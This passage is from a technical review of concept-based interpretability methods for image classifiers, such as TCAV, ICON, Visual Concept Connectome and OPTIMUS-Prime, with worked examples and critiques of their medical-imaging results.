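An earlier layer is worth the extra work when a concept from a late layer makes no sense, or when the question concerns a texture, a colour or a small part. CRAFT keeps the number of concepts manageable by returning to an earlier layer only for the unclear ones. The human evidence for this approach is modest, so an analyst should also try splitting the concept again at the late layer and check whether the earlier layer gives clearer groups.

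With labelled concepts, an analyst can use a separate layer for each, as CME does, but how easily a concept can be read from a layer is an unreliable guide to where it matters. Choosing the layer with the highest attribution is also unreliable, because Visual-TCAV's attributions tend to rise towards the output for any concept. It is better to report the scores for several layers, with the number of concepts and the output map used at each. If a concept's importance changes sharply between two layers, the analyst can intervene at both to find out whether the network has stopped using the concept or the measurement has failed.

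## How can the relation between concepts and predictions be shown?

The usual display is a bar chart with one bar for each concept's importance. Kazhdan and colleagues object that this leaves out the function connecting the concepts to the output. Little is missing if the output map q is affine, because the bars then add up to the score. But when concepts interact, or matter only beyond a threshold, the reader needs to see the shape of q.

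### Trees and pictures of activations

CME can use a decision tree as its fitted output map, which a reader can follow from top to bottom. The tree branches on shape for the network that classifies only shape, and on shape and scale for the 18-class network. A branch on position would have shown that the predictions depended on a concept the task does not require.

Decision trees quickly become too large to read easily. A tree with two-way splits needs at least 17 splits to separate 18 classes and at least 199 to separate 200 bird species. The CME paper draws trees only for the sprite networks. For the birds, an analyst could still print just the path that leads to the prediction for one photograph.

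Kazhdan and colleagues drew t-SNE plots to show the activations that p takes as input. t-SNE draws each image as a dot and tends to place images with similar activations near one another. The figure for the 18-class network has a column for each layer and a row for each concept. Colour shows the concept's value, and a green border marks the layer that CME chose. In the dense layers, the colours form separate clusters. For the bird network, the team plotted five important attributes at six layers. The colours separated much better after the last convolutional block, though many dots remained mixed.

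Separate blobs mean that images with the same concept value have similar activations, which is when Label Spreading works well. But t-SNE preserves neighbours rather than distances, so the sizes of the blobs and the gaps between them mean little. The layout also changes with the algorithm's settings and its random starting point.

Mixed colours are harder to interpret. If one channel records wing colour exactly while hundreds of others vary with the bird's pose and background, each image's nearest neighbours will share its pose rather than its wing colour, and the colours in the plot will mix. A linear probe could still read wing colour perfectly. Kazhdan and colleagues take the mixing in the bird panels as a sign that the probes will make errors. The probes did make errors, but the plot alone could not establish that they would.

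The panels also show nothing about q, since they depend only on h. Stacked bars like those of ICON quantify what each layer encodes, but they too omit the rule for combining concepts.

### An interaction that a bar chart hides

Take a network with a score for "large heart". Let c₁ be 1 if the shape is a heart and c₂ be 1 if it is large, with 0 otherwise, and let

score = −2 + 4·c₁·c₂.

The score for a large heart is 2. The baseline is the score with both concepts absent, which is −2. The table shows the bars that three rules would produce for the large heart.

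| Rule | Heart | Large | Baseline plus both bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Insertion | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Shapley values | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Occlusion assigns 4 to each concept, because removing either one lowers the score from 2 to −2. Insertion assigns 0 to each, because adding either one alone leaves the score at −2. Both totals miss the true score by 4, the additivity error. With Shapley values, whichever concept is added second raises the score by 4, so each gets 2 on average and the total is correct.

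The correct total does not make the chart a good description. The score −2 + 2c₁ + 2c₂ would produce exactly the same Shapley bars, but it gives a small heart 0 instead of −2. A two-way heat map, with one concept on each axis and colour for the score, distinguishes the two. Its four cells for the original score are:

| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Not a heart | −2 | −2 |
| Heart | −2 | 2 |

A decision tree expresses the same rule with three leaves. If the shape is not a heart, the score is −2. If it is a heart, the score is 2 when it is large and −2 when it is small. A tree that branches on size first would be equally correct, so the concept at the top of a tree is not necessarily the more important one.

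The 112 bird attributes form 6,216 pairs, so an analyst has to choose which heat maps to draw. She also has to fix the remaining concepts at some value or average over them. If the network responded only to large hearts on the left of the image, the score for large hearts would be 2 on the left and −2 on the right. A map averaged over position would show 0, although no large heart receives that score.

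### Response curves

When a concept can vary continuously, an analyst can plot the output against it. She adds t times a concept vector v to the activations a of one input, runs the remaining layers on the result and plots the logit for many values of t. A straight line means that each step has the same effect, while a bend suggests a threshold or saturation. It helps to draw a separate line for each input. In the large-heart network, the line for size would rise for hearts and stay flat for squares, and an average over all shapes would hide this difference.

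In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) plotted a version of this curve for several image classifiers. For 50 ImageNet classes, they chose one concept at random at each of four layers and subtracted increasing amounts of its vector from the activations. Accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions, which suggests that the classifiers rely more on the concept vectors than on arbitrary directions.

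A large enough push will disrupt any network, however, and may produce activations that no real input causes, such as negative values after a ReLU. The networks in this test needed pushes of different sizes to bring accuracy to zero, so Kowal and colleagues rescaled the horizontal axis to run from 0 to 1. Rescaling makes the curves easy to compare but removes the information needed to judge how far each push went beyond normal activations.

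Marking the range of real concept values under the curve is a sensible precaution, but it can fail. In the earlier square of animals, tigers are at (1, 1), zebras are at (−1, −1) and the score for stripes is 3a₁a₂. Moving a tiger's activations in a straight line to the zebras' corner takes them through the points (t, t), where the score is 3t². The curve starts at 3, dips to 0 in the middle and returns to 3. No animal has activations near the middle, so the dip doesn't show how the network treats real animals.

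A chart of how many animals have each value along the direction (1, 1) would make the middle look well supported, because lions and cows both have the value 0. But their activations lie far from (0, 0), and their actual score is −3. The analyst therefore needs to check how far each altered activation is from its nearest real neighbours in the whole space.

### Additive models over concepts

An additive model makes such curves part of the output map itself. It has the form

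q(c) = b + f₁(c₁) + f₂(c₂) + … + fₘ(cₘ),

where b is a constant and each f is a curve that the analyst can plot. Pairwise terms fᵢⱼ(cᵢ, cⱼ) can be added for interactions, at the cost of a heat map for each.

Without pairwise terms, the model cannot represent the large-heart rule. If the four combinations are equally common, the best additive approximation gives scores of −3, −1, −1 and 1 instead of −2, −2, −2 and 2. Every score still has the right sign. If a classifier outputs "large heart" whenever the score is positive, its additive approximation would match it on every image, so perfect fidelity to the classifier's outputs would not reveal the missing interaction.

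*CAT* (Duong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents an additive model with interactions for tabular data such as property listings. Users sort the input features into named groups, and a small neural network compresses each group into one number. A polynomial of order 2 or 3 then computes the prediction from these numbers. The team trains the whole model on the correct answers, so the polynomial's curves explain CAT rather than an existing network.

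In their main example, they sorted 126 features of Airbnb listings into six groups: amenities, host, listing terms, reviews, property and location. A second-order polynomial for the price over these six groups has 27 terms besides the constant, whereas one over the original features would have 8,127. The simplification reduces accuracy only slightly. CAT's error was 0.549, compared with 0.544 for an ordinary neural network and 0.513 for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees.

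Duong and colleagues plot a curve for each concept over pink bars that show how common each value is. They show the pairwise terms in a bar chart instead of heat maps. A single bar can convey the strength of a pairwise term because each one in this polynomial is a number times the product of two concepts. Each bar's length is the term's coefficient times the term's standard deviation, divided by the standard deviation of the price. Location and property have the longest bars among single concepts, and their product has the longest among the pairs. The bars show size but not sign, so a reader cannot tell whether an interaction raises or lowers the price.

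The separate curves can also mislead. With z₁ for amenities, z₅ for property and z₆ for location, the terms that involve only location are

1.73z₆ − 0.46z₆².

Location ranges from about −0.8 to −0.2 on the plot, and in the middle of that range location's own terms rise by about 2.2 per unit. But the polynomial also contains 2.15z₁z₆ and 2.28z₅z₆, which multiply location by amenities and by property. When amenities and property are in the middle of their plotted ranges, at about −2 and −1.1, these two terms fall by about 6.8 per unit of location. With the remaining terms included, the predicted price falls by about 5 per unit. A curve drawn from location's own terms would therefore slope upward for such a listing, even though the predicted price falls. Shifting each concept so that its average is zero would reduce this problem, because each curve would then describe a listing that is average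 in every other concept.

It is also unclear what a location value of −0.5 means. A network computes this value from neighbourhood, district, city, longitude and latitude, and that network is as opaque as any other. The polynomial only explains how the prediction is calculated from such values.

Duong and colleagues also applied CAT to photographs of celebrities, using nine concepts that another method had extracted without labels. The curve for skin tone showed that the model was more likely to classify people with darker skin as male. The paper describes the most influential concepts, including skin tone, as agreeing closely with human reasoning. The curve is worth plotting because an auditor might instead see it as evidence of bias in the model or its training data.

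### Graphs that link concepts across layers

All these displays connect one set of concepts to the output. A Visual Concept Connectome adds the steps in between, as a graph whose nodes are concepts at several layers and whose lines show how strongly earlier concepts contribute to later ones. Kowal and colleagues build it for one class at a time, from 50 images:

1. They divide each image into regions by clustering its activations, starting at the last chosen layer. At each earlier layer, they subdivide the regions found at the layer above.
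2. They cut out each region, pass it through the network with everything else set to zero, and average the resulting activations over positions. They then run k-means on the regions from all the images, with 25 clusters per layer, and discard the small clusters. The centre of each remaining cluster is a concept.
3. They train a CAV for each earlier concept and measure whether moving the activations along it brings the later layer closer to each later concept.

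Let D be the distance between the later layer's activations and the later concept's centre, and v the CAV of the earlier concept. The sensitivity for one region is then

S = −∇D · v,

where the gradient is taken with respect to the earlier activations. The weight of the line is the fraction of the later concept's regions for which S is positive. The published formula lacks the minus sign, which contradicts the accompanying explanation, since a step towards the later concept makes D smaller. For the lines from the last layer to the class, the team uses the ordinary TCAV score.

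As in TCAV, a line in the graph must pass a t-test, and its weight does not reflect the size of a concept's effect. The test uses 20 sets of random images. A graph of four layers takes about 15 minutes to compute, and one that covers every layer takes about 36 hours.

For the class "tow truck" in VGG16, the graph shows "wheel" and "asphalt" at one layer feeding into "wheel on the road" at the next. For "jay" in GoogLeNet, parts of birds, branches and background combine into whole birds, and the last layer separates blue jays from other jays.

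To test the weights, Kowal and colleagues averaged them over all the paths from each concept to the class. They compared this average with the sum of the class logits that the concept's regions produce on their own, and found a positive correlation in every network they tested. This is encouraging, but every path ends with a TCAV score for the class itself, and these scores could produce much of the correlation even if the lines between earlier layers were wrong. The sum also depends on how many regions a concept has.

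The graphs suggest that networks use about 20 concepts per class at roughly a third of their depth and about two in the final layer, typically the object and its background. The method may account for part of this trend, because each layer subdivides the regions of the layer above, which gives earlier layers more regions to group into concepts.

Kowal and colleagues also used the graphs to examine a photograph of a tricycle that ResNet-50 had classified as a rickshaw. They compared each region with the concepts in both classes' graphs. The wheel and handlebars lay closer to tricycle concepts, but the background and a collapsible hood lay closer to rickshaw concepts from the second of the four layers onwards. They suggest that these regions may have caused the error. Covering the hood and running the network again would have tested this directly.

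In *ConceptFlow*, Mu, Dou and colleagues (2025) draw links between individual filters using concepts that people have named. Their networks contain an attention module that assigns each image a set of concept weights that add up to 1. To measure what a filter contributes, they generate an image of the pattern it has learned, overlay it on many photographs and record the attention weights for each combination. They then draw a link from concept i at an earlier filter to concept j at a later filter if the absolute value of Spearman's rank correlation between the two concepts' weights exceeds a threshold.

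The links found in a network that sorts handwritten digits into even and odd ran from "vertical stroke" and "curve" to "cornered shape" and from there to "digit 7". These links may arise even if the network does not reason this way. Both sets of weights come from running the same complete network on altered copies of the same photographs, so they will tend to vary together even if one filter has no influence on the other. The weights also add up to 1, so a rise in one concept's weight forces others to fall, and taking the absolute value makes this count as a relation too.

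Mu and colleagues removed the connections between linked filters to see whether accuracy would fall. On the digits, accuracy fell from 99.6 percent to about 50 percent, the level of guessing, after they removed roughly 30 percent of the connections. Removing almost 95 percent of the connections between unlinked filters still left accuracy at around 60 percent. This is good evidence that the method finds connections the network needs, though it does not show that they carry the named concepts.

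On a second network, which separates carnivores from herbivores, accuracy fell to 40 percent. Mu and colleagues regard this as a sign of damaged semantic structure because 40 percent is worse than guessing. But the two classes make up 60 and 40 percent of the images, so a network that always predicted the less common class would also score 40 percent.

### Minimal sets of concepts

A set of concepts can express a rule without a picture. A set is sufficient if keeping its concepts fixed preserves the prediction however the other concepts change, and it is minimal if no smaller subset of it is sufficient. For a large heart, the only minimal sufficient set is {heart, large}, so the score needs both concepts. If either concept were enough on its own, there would be two minimal sufficient sets, {heart} and {large}.

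Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, compute such sets with a proof that they are sufficient. The method requires a linear last layer and inputs to that layer that stay between fixed limits, such as 0 and 1. Suppose the predicted class leads its only rival by

−1 + 4c₁ + 2c₂ − c₃,

and the values for one image are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which gives a lead of 3.4. To test whether c₁ is sufficient, set the other two to their worst possible values, c₂ = 0 and c₃ = 1. The lead is still 1.6, so no values of c₂ and c₃ can change the prediction. If c₁ is free instead and the other two stay fixed, the lead can drop to −0.2, so every sufficient set must contain c₁.

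With several rivals, the lead over each must stay positive. The algorithm starts with all the concepts and removes them one at a time as long as this holds. The resulting set is always minimal, but it depends on the order of removal and may not be the smallest possible.

The guarantee is exact, but the explanations are long. Hoarau and colleagues treat each of the 512 units in the final-layer features as a concept, whether or not it means anything to a person. On a classifier of cats, dogs and birds, the minimal sets averaged 354 units with the most careful order of removal and 434 with an arbitrary order. One reason is that the guarantee covers every combination of values between 0 and 1, including ones that no photograph would produce.

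Because a list of 354 units is too long to read, the method traces the selected units back to the pixels and displays a heatmap. The proof holds if the selected units keep their values, but it does not extend to the heatmap, because changing pixels outside the highlighted area could alter those units. The experiment also replaced the network's last two layers with a new linear layer trained on the same features, so the proof applies to the new classifier's predictions, not the original network's.

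Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues use concepts named by phrases in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026). They take a vector for each phrase from CLIP and learn linear maps between CLIP's activations and those of the classifier they want to explain. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when other concepts are erased from the activations. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. For the large heart, {heart} and {large} are both contrastive explanations.

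Strictly, an abductive explanation must hold for every combination of the other concepts. The vocabularies in these experiments contain 150 to 300 concepts, which gives too many combinations to check. Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original one. Under that assumption, a single check with all the other concepts erased is enough.

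The assumption can fail when a concept counts against the class. Suppose an image contains wheels, cargo and water, and the network answers "truck" if

−1 + 2·wheels + 3·cargo − 3·water

is positive. The score is 1 for the full image. It is also 1 with wheels alone, so {wheels} passes the check. Restoring the water lowers it to −2, so {wheels} is not sufficient after all. The paper offers empirical support for the assumption, but a formal guarantee for a particular network holds only if the assumption does.

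The team tested CLIP and versions of ResNet-18 and VGG19 on photographs of animals and objects and on satellite images. They looked for explanations shared across many images, such as images of all the cars that a network classified correctly. A single image could have hundreds of explanations, but in each of the four cases in the main results, at least one erasure method needed five or fewer to cover every image. Explanations with one or two concepts covered more images than longer ones. This is partly expected, because there are far more possible long sets of concepts and each is more specific.

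In some photographs, keeping "forest" was enough to preserve the prediction "deer", and keeping "harbour" was enough for "ship". These results may be a useful warning that the network relies on backgrounds. But one of the three erasure methods changes only the directions of the listed concepts. With that method, the kept concepts are sufficient only in combination with whatever the vocabulary doesn't describe, which might include the deer's antlers.

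The choice of erasure method also affects the explanations. For car images that ResNet-18 classified correctly, the same search found an average of 548 abductive explanations per image with one method and 92 with another. With the third, it ran out of time before finding any.

Canizales and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, to judge whether each concept was relevant to the class. Most explanations were at least partly plausible, but many mixed relevant and irrelevant concepts. "Fairy" and "coal" were among the most common explanations for CLIP's correct answers on farmland. Poor translation between networks cannot explain this, since CLIP was both the classifier and the source of the concepts. The vector for "coal" may overlap with something the classifier uses, such as dark soil. The explanation would then include a relevant vector under the wrong name.

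The papers on CME, the Visual Concept Connectome, ConceptFlow, CAT and OPTIMUS-Prime report no user studies of their displays, and a language model's judgement of relevance cannot replace one. Asking people whether a display is clear would not be enough, since confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' study. It would be better to test whether people can predict what happens when a concept is missing. A reader shown the Shapley bars for the large heart would probably expect a small heart to score 0, but the tree shows that it scores −2.

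## Does the network use the concepts that can be read from it?

Suppose a network predicts a brain disease from MRI scans using only the patient's sex, and its activations contain no other information. If half the patients are men, and 70 percent of the men but 30 percent of the women have a high income, a probe for income will be right 70 percent of the time by detecting sex. Yet the network would make the same disease prediction for two men with different incomes.

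Using a CAV leads to the same mistake. The vector that best separates high earners from low earners in these activations points along the direction for sex. A step in that direction changes the disease score, so TCAV would suggest that income matters.

Rane and colleagues warn about this confusion and cite two earlier findings on language models. Ravichander and colleagues found that probes could read concepts accurately even when the task did not require those concepts. Elazar and colleagues found that removing a property from the activations often left the predictions unchanged.

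### How ICON divides a layer's variance

ICON assesses all the concepts together. It needs a few hundred inputs that the network was not trained on, labelled with the concepts and the outcome (the correct answer to the network's task). The method treats the outcome as another concept. The analyst rescales every concept and every channel of the layer to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The first step is partial least squares. Let H hold the activations, with one row per input, and let C hold the concepts and the outcome in the same way. The method looks for two weight vectors of length 1, u for the channels and v for the concepts, that maximise the covariance

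Cov(Hu, Cv).

This gives one weighted sum of channels, Hu, and one weighted sum of concepts, Cv, that vary together as much as possible. The method then subtracts everything that varies with Hu from H and everything that varies with Cv from C, and searches the remainder for the next pair. It stops when a new pair would account for less than 1 percent of the total squared covariance.

Each sum Cv may mix several correlated concepts, such as sex, income and body mass index, so the second step divides the credit among them. ICON ranks the concepts by their squared weights in v and adds them one at a time to a regression that predicts Hu. Each concept gets credit only for the variance that the concepts before it did not explain. ICON scales these amounts by how much of the layer's variance Hu accounts for and adds them up over all the pairs. The layer's remaining variance is the unexplained share,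 so the concepts, the outcome and the unexplained share always total 100 percent.

Suppose a layer has one channel, whose activation is 0.8 times sex plus unrelated noise, and sex and income have a correlation of 0.5. Income alone would explain 16 percent of the activation's variance. ICON starts with sex, which has the larger weight and explains 64 percent. Income then adds nothing, and the remaining 36 percent is unexplained.

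That is the right answer, but the ranking can also create a difference between concepts that matter equally. Suppose the activation is now 0.5 times sex plus 0.5 times income plus noise, with a total variance of 1, and the two concepts together explain 75 percent. The concept ranked first gets 56 percent and the other gets 19, and chance variation in the sample decides the order. Shapley values would give each 37.5 percent. Rane and colleagues chose their rule because it reduces false alarms when an analyst is screening many concepts. An auditor should therefore not dismiss a concept with a small share if it is strongly correlated with one that has a large share.

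ICON displays the results as a stack of horizontal bars, one per layer, from the input at the bottom to the output at the top. Coloured segments show the concepts, and a black segment shows the unexplained share. An analyst can follow a concept up the stack to see whether it is still present at the output.

### Simulated images with known causes

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on artificial images in which they controlled what caused what. They defined 100 concepts. Thirteen changed only the image, and two changed both the image and the outcome. The other 85 had no effect on the image, though 60 of them were correlated with a concept that did. The team trained 90 networks to predict the outcome and gave each method 500 images and 30 of the concepts.

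Here, a concept's true importance at a layer is how much of the layer's variance results from changing that concept in the process that generated the images. A method's error is the share of total importance it assigns to the wrong concepts.

| Layer | ICON | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Second before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Last before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

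ICON was clearly better inside the network, although it still misplaced a third of the importance at the earlier layer. Its main strength was rejecting irrelevant concepts. As their correlation with a relevant concept rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance linear probes gave them grew at least eightfold, while the importance ICON gave them grew by at most a fifth.

At the last hidden layer, the method closest to ICON was partial R², which measures how much more variance the regression explains when a concept is added last. With about 5,000 images, it matched the accuracy that ICON reached with 250. Much of ICON's advantage is therefore that it needs less data, which matters in medicine, where labels are scarce.

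The comparison with probes and CAVs is less fair because the true importance is a share of variance, which is what ICON estimates. Probes measure how well a concept can be read, and TCAV measures how often the output responds to it, so both would show some error even if they measured these quantities perfectly. Rane and colleagues acknowledge this difference in scale.

### Skin cancer

In the skin-cancer test described earlier, ICON gave the lens artefact under 1 percent in the network trained without it, while a linear probe gave it up to 12 percent. Rane and colleagues also tested a timestamp that was absent from the training data of both this network and the one that had learned to use the lens artefact. They added the timestamp to images that already contained the artefact, which raised the correlation between the two from 0.32 to 0.95. In the network that used the artefact, ICON gave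 the timestamp less than 1 percent. One type of CAV gave it about 9 percent, and another ranged from 0.5 to 11 percent across test sets.

ICON also responded when a network had learned the shortcut. As the share of melanoma training images with the lens artefact rose from 0 to 90 percent across ten networks, ICON's score for the artefact at the output rose from about 0 to 43 percent.

All these percentages are shares of the variance that ICON could explain, not of the total variance. In the two networks for which the team published the full breakdown, the nine artefacts and nine diagnoses together left about 80 percent or more of the variance unexplained at every hidden layer. At the output, they left 55 percent unexplained in the clean network and 42 percent in the affected one.

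The tests for false alarms included data in which the artefact and melanoma had a correlation of 0.94, but the test for real shortcuts used data in which their correlation was only 0.30. When two variables are nearly inseparable, ICON gives almost all the credit to one of them, so it could attribute a real shortcut's influence to the diagnosis. An auditor with such data can't assume from a low score that the network doesn't use the artefact.

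### Binge drinking and brain age

The third experiment applied ICON to brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large health study, where nobody knew which concepts the network used. One network distinguished people who binge drink at least weekly from people who never do with 60.0 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. ICON attributed about 40 percent of the variance in the network's output to sex and, after accounting for sex, almost none to drinking. A linear probe also ranked sex highly, but gave weight to drinking, body mass index and past addiction as well.

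To check this, Rane and colleagues trained another network on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated. Its accuracy was 53.3 percent, so about two-thirds of the first network's advantage over guessing had disappeared. This shows that the network could learn little about drinking from the scans once sex no longer helped. The result is indirect evidence about the first network, since the second had different training data. Testing the first network separately on men and on women would have been more direct.

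The other network estimated people's ages with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed about 77 percent of the variance in its output to true age, less than 1 percent to the other 30 concepts together, and left about 22 percent unexplained. The probe ranked employment status, sex, reaction time, household income and blood pressure highest after age.

The team tested the five highest-ranked concepts from each method, eight different concepts in total, in two ways. First, they chose groups of people in which a concept was no longer correlated with age. If the network used the concept to predict age, its error should rise in these groups. They could find such groups for six of the concepts, and the average error changed by less than 0.07 years for each, which was not significant.

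The second test checked whether the network's estimate still varied with a concept after accounting for age and the other seven concepts. The estimate did vary with the date of the scan, reaction time and frequency of drinking, which were also ICON's top three. Neither test supported the concepts that only the probe had ranked highly: employment status, sex and income.

The agreement with ICON is encouraging but less exact than it looks. Blood pressure, which both methods had ranked fifth, narrowly missed the significance threshold of 0.00625, with a p-value of 0.0065. A significant result also does not mean that the network detects the concept itself. An MRI scan does not record how often someone drinks, so the network must be responding to brain features that vary with drinking.

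The 77 percent for age is weak evidence of how the network works. At a single output number, the share of the top-ranked variable is its squared correlation with the prediction, so any network that estimates age well will give age a large share, whatever features it uses. Including the outcome is meant to capture useful signals that nobody has named, such as the thinning of the brain's outer layer, but it would equally capture an unnamed shortcut that happened to track age.

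### Why variance is not influence

A concept can account for much of the variance in a hidden layer and have little effect on the output. Suppose a layer has ten channels with equal variance, nine recording sex and the tenth recording the size of a lesion, and the next layer adds the average of the nine to the tenth. Sex accounts for 90 percent of the variance and lesion size for 10 percent, yet both affect the result equally. If the next layer ignored the nine channels, sex would still account for 90 percent of the variance but would not affect the output.

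Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe the same effect in a network trained to report two independent yes-or-no features of its input. One feature was a linear function of the input and the other a complex non-linear one. The network learned both perfectly, and its last layer used both in the same way. But in the penultimate layer, the linear feature explained over 50 percent of the variance and the non-linear one only about 5 percent.

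*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reported this result and also confirmed, in some cases, that the network's output depended on the measured representations. Part of the reason for the gap is that networks learn easy features first. Training the hard feature first narrowed it. An auditor who ranks concepts by variance would therefore tend to favour simple ones, including shortcuts, which are often simpler than the medical signals they replace.

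In ICON's simulation, the 13 concepts that changed only the image accounted for 72 to 84 percent of the total true importance at the earlier hidden layer, but only 1 or 2 percent at the output. Even a method that recovered the true scores perfectly would therefore have assigned most of the importance at the earlier layer to concepts that hardly affected the prediction.

This is why Rane and colleagues advise following each concept to the output instead of reading a single layer. A share of variance is a share of the prediction only at the output, where ICON was no better than partial R².

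ICON also detects only linear relations. If a network stored stripes as the product of two channels, as in the square of animals, ICON could assign stripes a share of zero and count their contribution as unexplained. A large unexplained share may mean that a concept is missing from the list or that a listed concept is stored non-linearly, and ICON cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Changing the input or the activations

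An intervention tests a concept's influence directly, by changing the concept and observing the prediction. The most convincing version changes the input. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring medical AI safety*, inserted an artefact into training images of one class in each of three medical datasets. After training, they added the artefact to test images of every class. The skin-cancer classifier's accuracy fell from 87 to 28 percent. An artefact that covers a lesion could also lower accuracy by hiding evidence, so a network trained without the artefact is a useful control.

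Many concepts can't be pasted into an image or cut out of it. An analyst can instead edit the activations. If v is a concept vector of length 1 and t is its typical reading when the concept is absent, the edit is

a′ = a − (v·a − t)v.

This sets the reading along v to t and leaves the activation unchanged in every direction perpendicular to v. The rest of the network then computes a prediction from a′.

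Pahde and colleagues used an edit of this kind to suppress the artefacts in three ResNet-50 networks. They applied it either to every image or only to images that met a condition, such as a CAV detecting the artefact in them. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then accuracy on images with the artefact.

| Artefact | No edit | Edit on every image | Conditional edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens artefact, skin | 87%, 28% | 82%, 59% | 87%, 60% |
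| Timestamp, digestive tract | 97%, 62% | 83%, 92% | 97%, 92% |
| Extra brightness, chest X-rays | 81%, 44% | 72%, 76% | 81%, 76% |

The edit recovered 30 of the 35 points lost to the timestamp, so the vector captured most of what the network had used. It recovered only about half of the points lost to the lens artefact. The rest of the artefact's effect may lie in other directions, or the edit may also have removed useful information.

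Editing every image lowered performance by 14 points on digestive-tract images that contained no timestamp, so the vector must also have carried something else that the network needed. The conditional edit is a better repair because it avoids this loss by leaving most clean images unchanged, but the vector still represents more than the timestamp.

Judged by its TCAV score alone, the X-ray network would seem to have changed little after the edit. The score's distance from its neutral value of 0.5 fell only from 0.33 to 0.30, while accuracy on brightened images rose from 44 to 76 percent. TCAV doesn't measure the size of each response, so the score can stay nearly the same even when the responses become much smaller.

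If editing activations along a concept's vector changes the prediction, something along that vector matters, though it may be a correlated concept. Comparing the effect with that of random edits of the same size helps to rule out general disruption. The network may still use the concept even if the edit doesn't change the prediction. For example, if two channels carry the same value and the next layer takes the larger, erasing only one of them has no effect. It is therefore worth training a new probe on the edited activations, because if the probe can still detect the concept, the edit has not removed it.

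### Separating correlated concept vectors

Correlated concepts often have similar CAVs. In celebrity photographs, beards and neckties both appear almost exclusively on men, so an edit to one can change the other. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* trains the vectors for all labelled concepts together and minimises

L + α‖VVᵀ − I‖²,

where L measures how well the vectors fit their concepts, V holds one vector of length 1 per row and I is the identity matrix. The entries of VVᵀ are the cosines of the angles between the vectors, so the second term is zero only when they are all at right angles. The weight α sets the balance between the two aims.

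On the celebrity photographs, the vectors became almost perfectly perpendicular, and on average they separated images with and without each concept nearly as well as before. But the effect varied by concept, and in one network the vector for "pale skin" separated images better than before while the one for "young" did worse. When α was very large, the vectors stayed perpendicular but no longer identified their concepts reliably.

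The researchers then added each necktie vector to the internal representation of a model that generates faces. The ordinary CAV added neckties but also moustaches and glasses, while the perpendicular one added neckties and changed other features much less.

They also trained a classifier to detect blond hair, using photographs with an artificial timestamp on 40 percent of the images of blond people and 0.5 percent of the others. A white box appeared in half the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. Removing the ordinary timestamp vector slightly improved accuracy on images with timestamps but considerably reduced it on clean ones. Removing the perpendicular vector gave good accuracy on both.

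However, perpendicular vectors do not guarantee that removing one concept leaves the others unchanged. Suppose the network adds (1, 0) to the activations for each unit of necktie and (0.6, 0.8) for each unit of beard. A photograph with two units of necktie and five of beard has the activations (5, 4), and without the necktie it would have (3, 4).

- Erasing everything along (1, 0) gives (0, 4), which removes part of the beard.
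- Erasing everything along (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the beard's vector, gives (3.72, 4.96). This is 6.2 units of beard instead of 5.

The second edit leaves the reading along the beard's vector unchanged, but that reading was already too high because it included part of the necktie. The correct edit would measure the necktie's strength with one vector and subtract it along another, as in Doumanoglou and colleagues' separate decoding and encoding directions. If a network's own directions overlap, forcing the vectors not to overlap makes them easier to use separately but describes the network inaccurately. The method also needs labels for every concept it separates, so an unlabelled concept can remain mixed into any of the vectors.

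### CAVs that disagree between layers

The choice of layer can reverse a conclusion about a concept. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a network on artificial images of coloured, textured shapes. For the class "solid red squares", TCAV measured the influence of crosses as positive at one layer and negative at the next. Linear classifiers identified the shapes with more than 93 percent accuracy at every layer, so inaccurate classifiers do not explain the contradiction.

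The researchers also asked whether CAVs at two layers could ever have the same effect. Let f compute the later layer from the earlier one. The vectors v₁ and v₂ are consistent if, for every activation a,

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂.

They proved that, for a smooth f, this is possible only if f is a linear function plus a part that repeats exactly with each step of v₁. Real layers are unlikely to have this form. For example, no single v₂ works for a one-dimensional ReLU, because adding 1 to an input of 2 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to an input of −3 leaves the output at 0.

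Inconsistent vectors can still give TCAV scores that agree, so the team measured how often the scores conflicted. Their consistency score is 1 if the concept's influence has the same sign in every layer, and 0 if it is positive in half the layers and negative in the other half. The average was 0.841 for the artificial images and 0.868 for six classes and 16 concepts in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Most conclusions were fairly stable, but 23 percent of the consistency scores for the artificial images and 14 percent for ImageNet were 0.5 or lower, which means the influence in at least a quarter of the layers had the opposite sign from the rest.

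In one melanoma classifier, a ruler in the picture appeared to raise the melanoma score when tested at one layer and to lower it when tested at a later layer. The CAVs at the two layers were almost equally accurate, so their accuracy gave no reason to trust one result over the other. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers. Agreement between layers is then some evidence for a result, unless the method forces them to agree, as He and colleagues' merged vectors do.

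The images used for comparison can also change what a CAV represents. When Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs for clinical features such as irregular streaks against random skin images, the CAVs were only 50 to 65 percent accurate. Using images labelled as lacking the feature instead raised accuracy to between 60 and 75 percent. But the vectors for regular and irregular versions of a feature often became more similar to each other than to anything else, probably because they shared the same comparison images. The researchers concluded that they could not interpret either set of CAVs.

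A concept's score can also be consistent across layers and still be misleading. In one version of the artificial images, triangles could be any colour, but every red shape was a triangle. TCAV gave red a high score for the class "striped triangles" at several layers. Nicolson and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the vectors for red and triangle. They argue that the network probably does not use red, since it recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set. That shows the network doesn't need red, but it could still use red as extra evidence, which would never cause an error as long as every red shape is a triangle. Testing the network on red striped squares would show whether it does.

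### Necessary and sufficient concepts

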